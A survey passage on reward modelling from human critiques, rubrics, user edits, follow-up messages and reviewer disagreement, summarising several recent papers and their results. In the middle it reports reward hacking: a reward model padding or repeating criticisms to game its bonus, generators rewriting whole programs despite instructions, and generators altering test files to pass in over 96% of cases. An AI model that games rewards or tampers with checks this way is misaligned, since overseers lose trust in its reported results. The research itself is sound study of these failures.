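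Suppose the reviewer's only argument is that draft A omits the cost. If the model writes that A omits the cost and that B is better organised, precision is 1/2, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67. If it only praises B's organisation, F1 is 0. The reward is then:

- −1 for an assessment in the wrong format
- 0 for a wrong verdict
- 1 for a right verdict
- 1 + λ for a right verdict with an F1 above 0.5, where λ is a bonus of at most 1

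Only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs had human critiques. For the rest, a second model called MetaRM predicted the reward that a human critique would have led to. The researchers kept retraining MetaRM because its accuracy fell as the reward model's critiques changed. Giving this bonus reward only for pairs with human critiques worked worse than giving no bonus.

The bonus improved judging modestly. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 63.4% on seven benchmarks, compared with 61.6% for a version trained on verdicts alone. (The paper's overall figure of 64.8% doesn't match the seven scores listed beside it.) Two existing reward models built on the same base model averaged 57.6% and 58.9%, but they were trained on different data, so the gain of just under two points over the verdict-only version is the better estimate of what the critiques added.

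The difference was larger in the text the generators produced. Wang and colleagues trained one generator with each version of the reward model for 100 steps, then had four language models, rather than people, compare the generators' responses to difficult requests. On average, the judges preferred the generator trained with the critique-based version 52.3% of the time and the other 39.4% of the time, and the rest were ties. The preferred generator's responses were shorter, so a preference for longer responses doesn't explain the result.

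The reward model also learned to exploit the bonus. When the researchers rewarded recall alone, it listed as many criticisms as possible, which made it more likely to match the reviewer's. When they rewarded F1 instead, it eventually began repeating the same criticism, so they told GPT-5 mini to check for repetition first. This is the same overoptimisation that affects generators, occurring in the model that supplies their reward.

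### From critiques to keypoints in EnGRICH

A single similarity score also doesn't show which arguments the model missed. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps this information by using a large language model, Qwen3.7-Max, to turn each human critique into a short list of keypoints, such as "Draft A omits the cost". A smaller model then learns to write similar lists from the prompt and the two responses alone, so the method also works on pairs without a critique.

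A verifier, also a language model, compares the reward model's critique with the list. It counts the keypoints that the critique covers correctly (m), leaves out (u) or gets wrong (e). The score is:

Keypoint-F1 = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

Suppose there are three keypoints: A omits the cost, B is too long, and B's figure is correct. A critique that covers only the first scores 2/4, or 0.5. If it also claims that B's figure is wrong, the score falls to 2/5, or 0.4, so contradicting a keypoint lowers the score more than omitting it. As in the earlier method, the critique counts only if the verdict is right, and it can then raise the reward by up to 0.5.

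The keypoints also help when every verdict is wrong. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group, so it learns nothing from eight wrong assessments that all earn 0. Li and colleagues pick one of the eight, show the model which keypoints it missed or got wrong, and have it try again without revealing the reviewer's choice. If the new verdict is right, it replaces the old one.

They trained two models on 60,000 comparisons, 12,000 of them with human critiques. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

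| Training | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Imitating human critiques | 61.4% | 65.2% |
| DPO | 65.8% | 66.9% |
| GRPO, rewarding verdicts only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| RC-GRPO, rewarding matches with human reasons | 65.9% | 66.6% |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 66.2% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

EnGRICH gained about three points over rewarding verdicts alone. Wang and colleagues' method gained 0.3 points on one model and lost 0.2 on the other. Its earlier advantage may therefore depend on the base model or on having three times as many critiques. RC-GRPO was at a disadvantage because it could train only on the 12,000 pairs with human critiques.

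Human reasons don't fully explain EnGRICH's gain. When Li and colleagues stopped updating the model that writes the keypoints after its initial training on human critiques, average accuracy fell to 66.2% and 66.7%, close to the results for verdicts alone. For four-fifths of the pairs, the updates they removed relied on reviewers' choices without written reasons.

Training with EnGRICH's reward model also improved the generator's text. After 100 steps, a 4-billion-parameter generator fully followed 87.1% of a set of prompts whose instructions a program can check, up from 84.8% before training. With the verdict-only reward model, the figure fell to 83.7%. On a creative-writing test judged by a language model, the generator scored 15.2 before training, 19.2 after training with the verdict-only model and 21.4 after training with EnGRICH's.

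### Rubrics as rewards for the text

EnGRICH uses keypoints to check a critique, but developers can use a rubric to check the generator's text itself. For the budget summary, the reviewer's expectations become two checks, "states the cost" and "three sentences or fewer". A program can count the sentences, while a judge looks for the cost.

The next step is to combine the results into one reward. A weighted average adds the weights of the checks that a draft passes and divides the sum by the total weight of all the checks. An all-or-nothing reward is 1 if the draft passes every check and 0 otherwise. Suppose the cost requirement has twice the weight of the length limit, and draft C meets both.

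| Draft | States the cost | Three sentences or fewer | Weighted average | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | 0.33 | 0 |
| B | Yes | No | 0.67 | 0 |
| C | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |

If the generator has written only drafts like A and B, the all-or-nothing reward gives GRPO nothing to learn from. Longer rubrics make this problem worse. If a generator passes each of ten independent checks 70% of the time, it passes all ten only 2.8% of the time, and about four in five groups of eight responses contain no success. Judging errors also add up over ten checks, so a judge that recognises each passed check 95% of the time will give a perfect response full marks only 60% of the time.

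The weighted average avoids both problems, but it lets the generator offset an important failure with easy successes. If nine of ten equally weighted checks are about style, a summary that omits the cost can still score 0.9. Whoever writes the rubric also has to choose the weights, and so decide how much brevity is worth giving up for completeness, whereas a Bradley–Terry reward model estimates that trade-off from reviewers' choices.

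A compromise is to make the essential checks compulsory and average the rest. Both critique-training methods do something similar by ignoring the critique when the verdict is wrong. When Wang and colleagues removed this condition, average accuracy fell from 63.4% to 62.8%, and critique quality stopped improving late in training.

### Standards from specialists

General reviewers may not know what makes a good scientific paper. In *Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation* (2026), Şahinuç, Dutta and Gurevych trained SciRM, a 7-billion-parameter pointwise model. Its input includes the text, the criteria, the scale and an example for each possible score. One criterion is whether sentences citing a paper are consistent with that paper. Others cover how useful a peer review is to the paper's authors. Because the criteria are part of the input, users can change them without retraining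 the model.

The reward depends mainly on whether the final score is correct, with a penalty for assessments that are too short or too long. In a second stage, the model reconsiders its assessment against the criteria. Its reward is 1 for correcting a wrong score, 0.5 for keeping a correct one, −0.5 for failing to correct a wrong one, and −1 for replacing a correct score with a wrong one.

SciRM was 71% accurate at rating peer reviews, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2 and 49% for its base model. The evidence that it can handle new tasks is weaker. In one test, it had to decide whether two summaries agreed about a paper's novelty. The second training stage raised accuracy from 61% to 74%, but 56 of the 76 pairs agreed, so answering "agree" every time would also have scored 74%. Şahinuç and colleagues suggest using SciRM to train generators but haven't yet done so.

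Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026), in *IntelliAsk*, did train a generator, in this case to write the questions that a peer reviewer might ask about a paper. Experts marked 572 questions, yes or no, on three criteria:

- effort: answering the question takes real thought
- evidence: the question is backed by specific content from the paper
- grounding: the question concerns this paper's actual methods or claims, and couldn't be asked of almost any paper

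A reward model learned to predict the three marks, and their sum became the reward, which amounts to a rubric with equal weights. It predicted 72% of the marks correctly, compared with 53% for GPT-5.

Experts then rated questions from several sources without knowing who or what had written them. Human questions averaged 1.57 out of 3, compared with 0.80 for OpenAI's o3, 0.66 for IntelliAsk and 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper's abstract describes IntelliAsk as better than "strong baselines", which is true of Gemini but not of o3. IntelliAsk and Gemini both scored 0.13 on evidence, while the human questions scored 0.46.

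The experts didn't rate the model that IntelliAsk started from. IntelliAsk's improvement from 0.28 to 0.55 was measured with the same reward model used to train it, so some of the gain may be overoptimisation. A smaller model trained to copy human questions did worse, though. It picked up reviewers' tone, but its score only rose from 0.02 to 0.03.

### Whether written reasons make the reward more faithful

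The claim that written reasons make the reward more faithful could mean that the reasons lead to better verdicts, match the reviewer's own reasons, or actually determine the verdict. The evidence is strongest for better verdicts. Besides the result from Song and colleagues, removing the reasoning from the two-stage version of SciRM lowered its average accuracy by 8 percentage points.

Training on human critiques brings a model's reasons closer to the reviewer's, but the two still differ widely. In EnGRICH, the critique reward cut the share of right verdicts with poorly matching critiques from 26% to 17% on the larger model and from 34% to 28% on the smaller one. On a stricter measure, which matches individual claims, the larger model's agreement with human critiques was 0.19 out of 1, up from 0.15 without the critique reward. Some of the mismatch may arise because reviewers leave out real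 errors. For example, if a reviewer mentions only a missing cost, a model that also notices a real arithmetic error gets a lower score.

There is little evidence that the written reasons determine the verdict. Song and colleagues had GPT-5 predict the scores from the critiques alone, and its predictions had a 0.89 correlation with the real scores. But critiques written to justify scores already decided would produce the same correlation. A better test would be to add the cost to draft A and check whether a model whose critique had noted the omission now gives a higher score.

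Rubrics make the criteria visible, but they can still omit what the reviewer cares about. In the budget example, a three-sentence summary with the wrong cost passes both checks because neither requires the figure to be correct. Automatic tests can miss such gaps too. Li and colleagues measured whether each of their generated keypoints was correct, but not whether the list left anything out.

### When the critic is also a model

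Human critiques are expensive, so developers often have a language model supply the preferences instead. The best-known example is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. People write a set of principles, a language model uses them to choose between responses, and its choices replace reviewers' choices as training data. Şahinuç and colleagues note that the principles become fixed during training, which makes the approach hard to apply to tasks whose criteria differ or conflict.

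In this arrangement, people still set the principles, but the model interprets them for each text. If a principle calls for a "clear" summary, the model applies its own standard of clarity, which may differ from the reader's. The test on 49 critiques suggests that this is risky when the model has no human answer for comparison. GPT-5 mini identified sound critiques no better than chance on its own, but was right 86% of the time when given what the reviewer had written.

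Even methods that start from human critiques use models for much of the work. In EnGRICH, one model turns the critiques into keypoints, a second writes keypoints for the other 48,000 pairs, and a third checks the reward model's critiques against them. GPT-5.5 then measures the quality of the result. If these models all give too little weight to something readers care about, developers can't detect that from the models' agreement. They would need people to review a sample of the keypoints and critiques, including some from the pairs that no person had explained.

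## Learning from edits and follow-up requests

When a reviewer edits a draft, she shows what she thinks is wrong with it, as she would in a critique, and also writes a better version that she is willing to use. Developers don't have to pay for this information, because people edit drafts in the course of their own work.

### One edit, three training signals

Suppose draft B of the budget summary has five sentences and 80 words. The reviewer deletes two sentences, 30 words in all, and changes "expenditure" to "spending". Call the result B′. Developers can use this edit in three ways:

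- **Text to imitate.** They train the generator to make B′ more probable in response to the original request.
- **Preference pair.** B′ becomes the chosen response and B the rejected one, ready for DPO.
- **Cost.** They measure how much the reviewer changed and train the generator to write drafts that need fewer changes.

The usual measure is the Levenshtein edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. This edit takes 30 word deletions and one word substitution, so the distance is 31. Dividing by the draft's length of 80 words gives a normalized distance of 0.39, which makes short and long drafts comparable. An unedited draft has a normalized distance of 0. The normalized distance can exceed 1 if the reviewer's version is longer than the draft and shares little with it.

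Imitation assumes that the edited version, B′, is what the reviewer wanted, while the preference pair assumes only that B′ is better than the original, B. A penalty based on the size of the edit captures how much she changed but not what she wrote.

### What each signal can achieve

In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) proved limits on how far a generator trained on each signal can fall short of the best one. They define the best generator as the one that minimises the expected edit cost plus a KL penalty, so its formula is the one given earlier for π*, with negative edit cost as the reward.

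The limit for imitation depends on γ, the smallest chance that a single edit turns a draft into the ideal text. D is the distance between the original generator and the best one, on a scale where 0 means they write the same texts equally often and 1 means they have no texts in common. After one round of editing, the distance is at most (1 − γ)D. If D is 0.5 and γ is 0.8, the distance is at most 0.1. If users make only partial improvements and γ is 0.2, it can be as much as 0.4. A generator that imitates the edited texts keeps that distance however many edits it learns from.

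Preference pairs avoid this limit, because even a partial improvement shows which text is better. The proof relies on an assumption about edits in opposite directions. Let q(y′ | y) be the probability that a user turns draft y into y′. Then:

q(y′ | y) / q(y | y′) = π*(y′) / π*(y)

A pair containing y and y′ can arise in two ways: the generator writes y and the user changes it to y′, or the reverse. The probability of the first is π_ref(y) q(y′ | y), and that of the second is π_ref(y′) q(y | y′). Dividing the first by the sum of the two, and substituting the assumption and the formula for π*, gives the probability that y′ is the edited version:

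σ((c(y) − c(y′)) / β)

Here c is the expected edit cost. This is the Bradley–Terry model with lower cost in place of a higher score, which justifies using DPO on edits.

Real users may not satisfy the assumption, because some edits are easier than others. Cutting two sentences takes seconds and writing two takes minutes, so users will shorten a five-sentence summary more often than they lengthen a three-sentence one, even if the two are equally good. DPO would then learn a preference for brevity that comes only from the effort of editing. The guarantee for pairs also requires edits that cover the kinds of text a trained generator might write.

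Learning from the amount of editing requires a model that predicts how much editing a draft will need. In Misra and colleagues' analysis, this method is the most efficient when the conditions for the other two fail, as long as the amount of editing follows a simple rule and the data cover what the best generator would write.

### Combining the signals

The researchers tested their theory on summaries and emails. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the drafts, and a larger language model simulated the user by editing them to fit hidden preferences. These preferences, such as bullet points or a formal greeting, varied with the type of source document. A "strong" user edited for every preference at once, and a "weak" user for only some. After training on 10,000 emails or 20,000 summaries, each generator wrote 200 new drafts for the strong user. The table gives the average edit cost as a proportion of draft length,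 so lower is better.

| Generator | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Imitation and DPO losses added together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among trained generators during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

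As the theory predicts, imitation did much worse with partial edits. On summaries, it was hardly better than no training. DPO worked adequately with partial edits, but it did worse than no training when it learned from the strong user's summaries. DPO generators tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to trim the repetition before measuring the cost.

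The last row describes a method that trains the other three generators and picks one for each new draft. It favours the generator with the lowest average edit cost so far, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried, so that one bad draft doesn't rule a generator out. Misra and colleagues recommend this method because its largest gap to the best result in any column was 0.159, the smallest of any method. The largest gap for adding the losses was 0.161, and the difference between the two is much smaller than the variation between runs. Both clearly beat imitation (0.58) and DPO (0.87).

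The researchers used the edit cost only to choose between generators. They didn't train a generator directly on it, because they found the method too hard to implement. No person edited the drafts.

### PRELUDE and written preferences

An earlier approach leaves the generator's parameters unchanged. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) points out that training a separate model for every user is expensive and could invalidate the original model's safety testing. In the paper's framework, PRELUDE, a language model writes a short description of what the user seems to prefer and adds it to later prompts. After the budget edit, the description might be "three sentences, plain words".

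Their algorithm, CIPHER, works as follows:

1. It finds the past requests most similar to the new one and retrieves the descriptions saved with them.
2. A language model merges these into one description, which the generator follows when it writes the draft.
3. The user edits the draft. If the edit distance is small, CIPHER saves the description unchanged. Otherwise the language model proposes a preference that would explain the edit, and CIPHER saves that instead.

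With GPT-4 as both the generator and the simulated user, the best versions reduced total edit distance over 200 drafts by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. Giving the generator the true preferences reduced the distance by 86% and 94%. Retrieving similar requests was essential. When the researchers instead used one description for every kind of document, summaries needed 20% to 35% more editing than with no learning.

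The only human participants were seven evaluators, who preferred CIPHER's summaries in 11 of 15 comparisons with a method that puts past edits directly into the prompt.

The user can read and correct a written description, but not a model's parameters. She may need to correct it, because one edit often has several explanations. Deleting two sentences fits both "keep it short" and "leave out the background", which lead to different summaries next time.

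### How predictable edits are

These methods work only if the generator can anticipate what a user will want changed. Kikuta (2026) measured this in *Edit Recommendation* using EditRecBench, a benchmark of 1,136 test cases with requests from real ChatGPT conversations. A language model reads the conversation up to the latest draft and makes five guesses about the user's next edit request. A judge breaks the actual request into separate changes, and a guess counts only if it covers all of them. The judge agreed with a person on 93 of 100 cases.

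The best model, gpt-6.1-sol, included the actual request among its five guesses in 47% of cases, and its first guess was right in 28%. Some requests are routine, and guessing the same five popular ones every time, such as "make it shorter", matched 17% of cases, compared with 10% for Llama 3.1 8B. The best model matched 66% of requests for one change but only 13% of requests for three or more.

The best model's success rate was 57% when the request added no new information and 18% when it did. In one case, the chatbot had polished an email asking for a training session. The user then wanted to add that the session could take place during the team's regular Monday meeting, which had not come up in the conversation.

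The same difficulty affects any reviewer model that has access only to the conversation. Suppose two users send identical requests and receive identical drafts, but only one has a Monday meeting. The model has to make the same prediction for both. More data or a larger model can improve its estimate of how many users will ask for such an addition, but can't identify which ones will. To identify those users, the model needs other information, such as their calendars, or it has to ask them.

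At least one of the tested methods guessed correctly in 30% of the cases with new information, so the 18% is not a fixed ceiling. A reward model's task is also easier in one respect, because it only has to predict the user's dissatisfaction, not her exact request. But every case in EditRecBench contains an edit request, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can tell when a user will want no changes.

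### Choosing which drafts to send to an editor

Predicting whether someone would change a draft is useful when review is expensive. For example, a city that produces thousands of summaries can't have a finance specialist check them all. In *Edit Discovery in Human–AI Interactions*, Mirrokni, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) study how to choose which drafts a reviewer should see.

Let η be the probability that the editor would change a draft, and c the cost of having her check it. Developers set a budget and a limit on the share of checked drafts that she merely confirms. Within those constraints, they want as few faulty drafts as possible among the ones they skip. The researchers proved that the best rule is to send a draft to the editor when:

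η > α + βc

A stricter limit on confirmations raises α, and a tighter budget raises β. With α at 0.3 and β at 0.02 per minute, a summary that takes five minutes to check needs an edit probability above 0.4, and a report that takes twenty minutes needs one above 0.7.

Nobody knows η in advance, so a model estimates it from the editor's past decisions. After each batch, α rises if she confirmed more drafts than the limit allows and falls if she confirmed fewer. Mirrokni and colleagues proved that the average confirmation rate over T batches exceeds the limit by at most (1 + γ)/(γT), where γ now means the size of the adjustment. With γ at 0.1 and 250 batches, the excess is at most 0.044, even if the kind of draft changes over time.

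Developers may never find out about edits the model failed to predict, because nobody learns what the editor would have done with a skipped draft. This can bias the model. If it gives short, fluent summaries a low edit probability, few of them reach the editor, and when some contain false figures, the model gets too few examples to correct its estimate. The collected edits then mostly show faults the model could already detect, and a generator trained on them will learn little about the others. Developers could reduce the bias by also sending the editor a small random sample of the skipped drafts. If the sample is 2%, each fault found in it represents about fifty among the skipped drafts.

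In experiments on four sets of mathematics, science and factual questions, the editor could check half the answers. A small learned estimator missed fewer edits than the 70-billion-parameter model that wrote the answers did when asked to pick the doubtful ones. However, an "edit" usually meant that the answer was wrong according to the benchmark. The researchers also drew 2,500 answers with replacement for each test. One set had only 500 problems, so each could come up about five times, and this repetition may have helped the estimator because it learns during the test. The researchers didn't test whether training on the discovered edits improves a generator.

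### Follow-up messages as feedback

Chatbot users often respond to a bad reply by sending another message instead of editing it. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify user messages in a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. About 26.5% of the messages asked for another attempt and included feedback.

The generator learns from such a message by using it to rewrite its earlier reply. DPO then trains the generator to prefer the rewrite over the original. Each pair of replies comes with a description of the user's preferences, based on their past conversations. For requests without a follow-up, a reward model uses the same description to pick the best and worst of 64 replies.

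The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B this way and had OpenAI's o3 compare its replies with ChatGPT's original ones. The rewriting method raised Llama's win rate from 32.5% to 52.0%. The win rate still reached 46.3% when the rewrites were made without the user's feedback and the earlier reply, so access to them accounted for less than a third of the gain. In a sample of replies judged by ten people, the trained model's were preferred to the untrained model's 72.6% of the time. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) also compares revisions made with and without human feedback and concludes, as its title states, that the feedback provides a unique signal that LLMs cannot detect.

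User messages are noisy, however. Win rate rose by 23.4 points with quality filtering but only 2.5 points without it. The filter included an existing reward model and discarded any rewrite that the model scored below the original, so follow-up messages supplemented a reward model in this experiment rather than replacing it. The researchers had also replaced ChatGPT's replies in the training conversations with new ones from Llama, so the users' complaints were originally about different text.

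*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested whether it helps to use the content of a complaint as well as the fact that the user complained. It helped on short questions written for a benchmark, but not on longer and more complex ones.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) skips the rewrite and looks for the part of the reply that caused the complaint. For each token in the original reply, it computes:

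ln P(token, given the follow-up message) − ln P(token, without it)

If the reviewer replies "three sentences, please", the generator should assign lower probability to the fourth and fifth sentences of its response once that message is in its input. A token whose probability falls from 0.5 to 0.05 gets a signal of −2.3, and training makes that token less probable. The result resembles an edit, but it depends on the generator's existing ability to interpret the complaint.

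### A discriminator trained on human writing

Developers can also do without reactions to the generator's text and collect examples of good human writing. A discriminator is a model that estimates the probability, D, that a text came from the human examples and not from the generator. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, multiply this by the result of a correctness check:

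Reward = (1 if correct, 0 if not) × D

The ideal discriminator gives a text the value h / (h + g), where h and g are the probabilities that a human and the generator would write it. In one experiment, a generator trained only to win a judge's comparisons gave more than half its stories an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. If tone were the only difference and the generator's share were exactly half, an ominous story would get 0.1/0.6, or 0.17, and any other story 0.9/1.4, or 0.64. The generator could then raise its score by writing fewer ominous stories, until the shares matched and both values were 0.5. The discriminator has to keep training alongside the generator, because a fixed reward model that scored ominous stories highly would go on rewarding them.

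The method did well on three tasks:

- **Fixing bugs.** Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, and the generator changed about as much code as human programmers did. A generator rewarded only for passing tests rewrote whole programs, although its prompt told it not to.
- **Writing stories.** The win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%. Training on the judge's verdicts alone did slightly better, but its stories were much less varied.
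- **Solving arithmetic problems.** The generator could cheat by altering the test file. It did so about 1% of the time, compared with over 96% for generators trained on the test results alone, with or without a KL penalty. The examples in this task came from another language model, and a tenth of them cheated too.

Without the correctness check, the discriminator didn't improve accuracy on the bugs, because a faulty fix can look just as human as a working one. When it received whole stories, it also relied heavily on length as a shortcut, and the generator's stories swung between longer and shorter during training. Damani and colleagues therefore gave it summaries of each story's plot, style and tone instead. This made training more stable, but developers must then decide which features of human writing the generator should match.

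### Silence, small edits and missing information

Edit-based training usually treats an unedited draft as a success, with a penalty of 0. But a reviewer in a hurry may send out a five-sentence summary because cutting it isn't worth her time. A lack of feedback is even harder to interpret in a chat. Only 1.25% of the messages that Jin and colleagues classified expressed satisfaction, while 40% contained a new request instead. Some of the users who moved on had what they needed, and others may have given up. A lack of edits is better evidence of a good draft when the reviewer must read it and take responsibility for it, as a doctor does when signing a note.

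The size of an edit is also a poor guide to the seriousness of the fault. Changing "4.2 million" to "42 million" takes one substitution, while cutting two sentences takes 30 deletions. A generator trained on edit distance would therefore be rewarded thirty times as much for fixing the length as for fixing the figure. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) separates such changes by dividing each revision into "atomic edits", the smallest changes that each serve a single intention. Developers can then keep some of a reviewer's changes and undo others before training.

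There is good reason to undo some edits before training a generator on them. Jeong and colleagues studied medical notes from 30,000 patient visits, drafted by a commercial AI tool and edited by clinicians. They estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the tool's inputs didn't support. For example, a doctor might add a recent test result that the tool never received. The draft wasn't at fault, and a generator trained to imitate the edited note may learn to invent test results.

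The real notes are confidential, so the researchers tested this on a public collection of hospital records. Three language models wrote summaries, and GPT-5.5 edited them to match the ones that clinicians had written. Training on these edits made the models include more of what clinicians considered important, but also more claims that the records didn't support. One model's accuracy rating fell from 3.39 to 1.94 out of 5. When the researchers undid the unsupported edits before training, the models kept much of the improvement with little or no loss of accuracy. Nurse practitioners compared the results for ten patients. In eight cases, they judged the untrained model's summary better supported than that of the model trained on the raw edits. The model trained without the unsupported edits did at least as well as the untrained one in nine cases.

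GPT-5.5 also decided which edits to undo, and it made mistakes. In one check, it agreed with clinicians 78% of the time on whether the records supported an edit. It agreed with nurse practitioners only 52% of the time on whether an edit was a general improvement or a personal preference.

Finally, an edit can't correct an error that the reviewer doesn't notice. If the cost in draft B is wrong and she leaves it, the same figure appears in B′, and imitation trains the generator to repeat it. Because the figure is in both drafts, its effect largely cancels out in the preference pair, and it adds nothing to the edit distance. Undoing unsupported edits doesn't help either, because that only affects what the reviewer changed.

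## When reviewers want different things

Most of the methods described so far pool the labels of many reviewers as if one person had given them all. If two reviewers disagree about a pair of drafts, the reward model treats the disagreement as random. Some disagreement is random, but a finance director who needs the costs and a resident who wants three sentences will keep disagreeing however many labels are collected.

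### Telling lasting disagreement from random error

Suppose reviewers split evenly between two drafts. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, analyse three situations that would produce this result:

- Every reviewer picks at random.
- Half the reviewers always prefer one draft, and half always prefer the other.
- No reviewer has a preference, but the form makes them choose.

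Developers should average out randomness in reviewers' choices, but lasting differences between reviewers may call for different drafts for different readers. If reviewers have no preference, developers may need to ask a better question. No number of anonymous two-way choices can distinguish these three situations.

Asking the same reviewer twice separates chance from lasting disagreement. Saravanan and colleagues proved that:

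Disagreement rate between two reviewers − disagreement rate between one reviewer's two answers = τ/2

τ is the variance across reviewers of each reviewer's long-run average choice, with choices coded as +1 or −1. If 60% of reviewers always choose the short draft and 40% never do, two different reviewers disagree 48% of the time and no reviewer disagrees with herself, so τ is 0.96. If every reviewer instead has a 60% chance of choosing the short draft, two choices differ 48% of the time whether they come from the same reviewer or different ones, so τ is 0.

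The formula assumes that a reviewer's second answer doesn't depend on her first. If she remembers her first answer and repeats it, random error will look like lasting disagreement. A "no preference" button identifies the remaining case. Saravanan and colleagues tested all this only on artificial data, and they caution that lasting disagreement isn't always a legitimate difference in values. For example, a reviewer who misreads every table will also consistently disagree with her colleagues.

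### A mild majority and a strong minority

Suppose 60% of readers prefer the short budget summary by one unit of benefit, and 40% prefer the draft with the costs by ten.

| Draft | Benefit to the 60% | Benefit to the 40% | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| With costs | 0 | 10 | 4.0 |

If every reader chooses the draft she prefers, the short one wins 60% of comparisons, although the other is better by 3.4 units on average. A Bradley–Terry reward model scores the short draft 0.405 higher and predicts that each reader has a 60% chance of choosing it. This is wrong for every reader, since each would choose it either always or never. Training with a low β then turns the 60–40 split in readers' choices into a 98–2 split in the generator's outputs.

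The votes don't measure how much anyone cares. If the minority preferred the costs by only one unit, the short draft would be better on average by 0.2 units. If they preferred the costs by more than 1.5 units, it would be worse on average, but the votes would be the same in both cases. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that no deterministic method can always rank options correctly by average benefit from such choices, even with unlimited comparisons of every pair.

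Inconsistent choices can reveal something about how strong readers' preferences are. Suppose each reader follows the Bradley–Terry rule, with benefit as the score. The mild majority would then pick the draft that benefits them less 27% of the time and the strong minority almost never would, so the draft with the costs would win 56% of all comparisons. But a developer can infer strength from these choices only if she knows how consistently people choose at a given strength of preference. A careful reader with a mild preference can produce the same record as a careless reader with a strong one. Anonymous data also don't show which choices came from the same reader. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extended the impossibility result to reviewers who choose with this kind of randomness.

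### Reward-model training as an election

Pooled comparisons measure popularity. The theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues mentioned earlier shows that a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks texts by their Borda count, or average chance of winning a comparison. The name comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points for their place on each ballot.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, a small penalty on large scores, and a model flexible enough to give every text its own score. It covers only the order of the scores. The Borda order matches the order of average benefits if readers' opinions vary around the average in the same way for every text, independently across texts, and without an unusual distribution. The budget example does not meet this condition because readers disagree far more about the draft with the costs than about the short one.

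A Borda count also depends on which other texts each text is compared with. Shirali and colleagues estimated the preferences of political groups from 1,519 Pew survey questions and asked how the ranking of the answers would change if developers sampled the comparisons differently. The order could change in 306 questions, and the top answer could change in 136 of those. Half of the changes required moving less than 23% of the sampling probability from one answer to another.

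Another of their examples concerns summaries of three lengths and three equally common types of reader:

| Length | Type A | Type B | Type C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average but the highest Borda count. If every reviewer always chose the length they preferred, the medium summary would beat each of the others in two-thirds of comparisons. With Bradley–Terry randomness, it wins only 50.3% of comparisons, which still puts it first. Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion", though someone who wants every reader to get something might call it a fair compromise.

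People also have a reason to vote tactically in elections. Suppose the budget example had a third, useless draft. If everyone votes honestly, the short draft wins 60% of its comparisons with the draft that includes the costs and all of its comparisons with the useless one, for an average of 80%. The draft with the costs averages 70%. But if the minority who prefer the draft with the costs falsely report that the useless draft is better than the short one, the short draft's average drops to 60% and the draft with the costs comes first. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that reviewers who want to influence a model have an incentive to misreport their preferences like this.

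### When choices reveal types of reviewer

If reviewers come in different types, developers might hope to work out the types from their choices. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (2025), by Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, shows that pairwise choices can't identify the mix of types when each reviewer compares only one pair and scores texts by a weighted sum of their features. Raheja and Pochhi cite this paper but credit the result to Qin and colleagues.

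The proof uses two groups with opposite preferences, like the reviewers in the earlier example who ranked three drafts ABC and CBA. If half the reviewers add 2 points for each step up in length and the other half subtract 2, every comparison splits 50–50, regardless of the number of reviewers. The split would be the same if nobody cared about length.

Asking each reviewer to pick her favourite of three texts can distinguish reviewers who disagree about length from reviewers who don't care about it. With the same weights, 44% of reviewers pick the short draft, 12% the medium one and 44% the long one. If nobody cared about length, each draft would get a third of the choices. Under the linear model, one choice per reviewer identifies the whole distribution of preferences, given infinitely many reviewers. This requires that the texts vary enough in every relevant feature, that extreme preferences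 are rare enough, and that the texts a reviewer sees don't depend on her preferences.

Pairwise comparisons can also work if developers record which reviewer labelled each pair. But each reviewer then has to compare at least as many varied pairs as there are features to weigh, and a realistic reward model has a very large number of features.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested three-way choices on simulated reviewers with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Accuracy for the opposites rose from 51.5% and 55.0% with two-way choices to 58.4% for both, while accuracy for the third personality fell from 65.1% to 63.4%. Models given each reviewer's type reached 71% to 77%. A choice among three texts also provides more information than a choice between two, which may explain some of the gain.

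### Predicting a spread of scores

Reward models can represent disagreement without identifying anyone. In the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced, the model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each text:

P(A chosen) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

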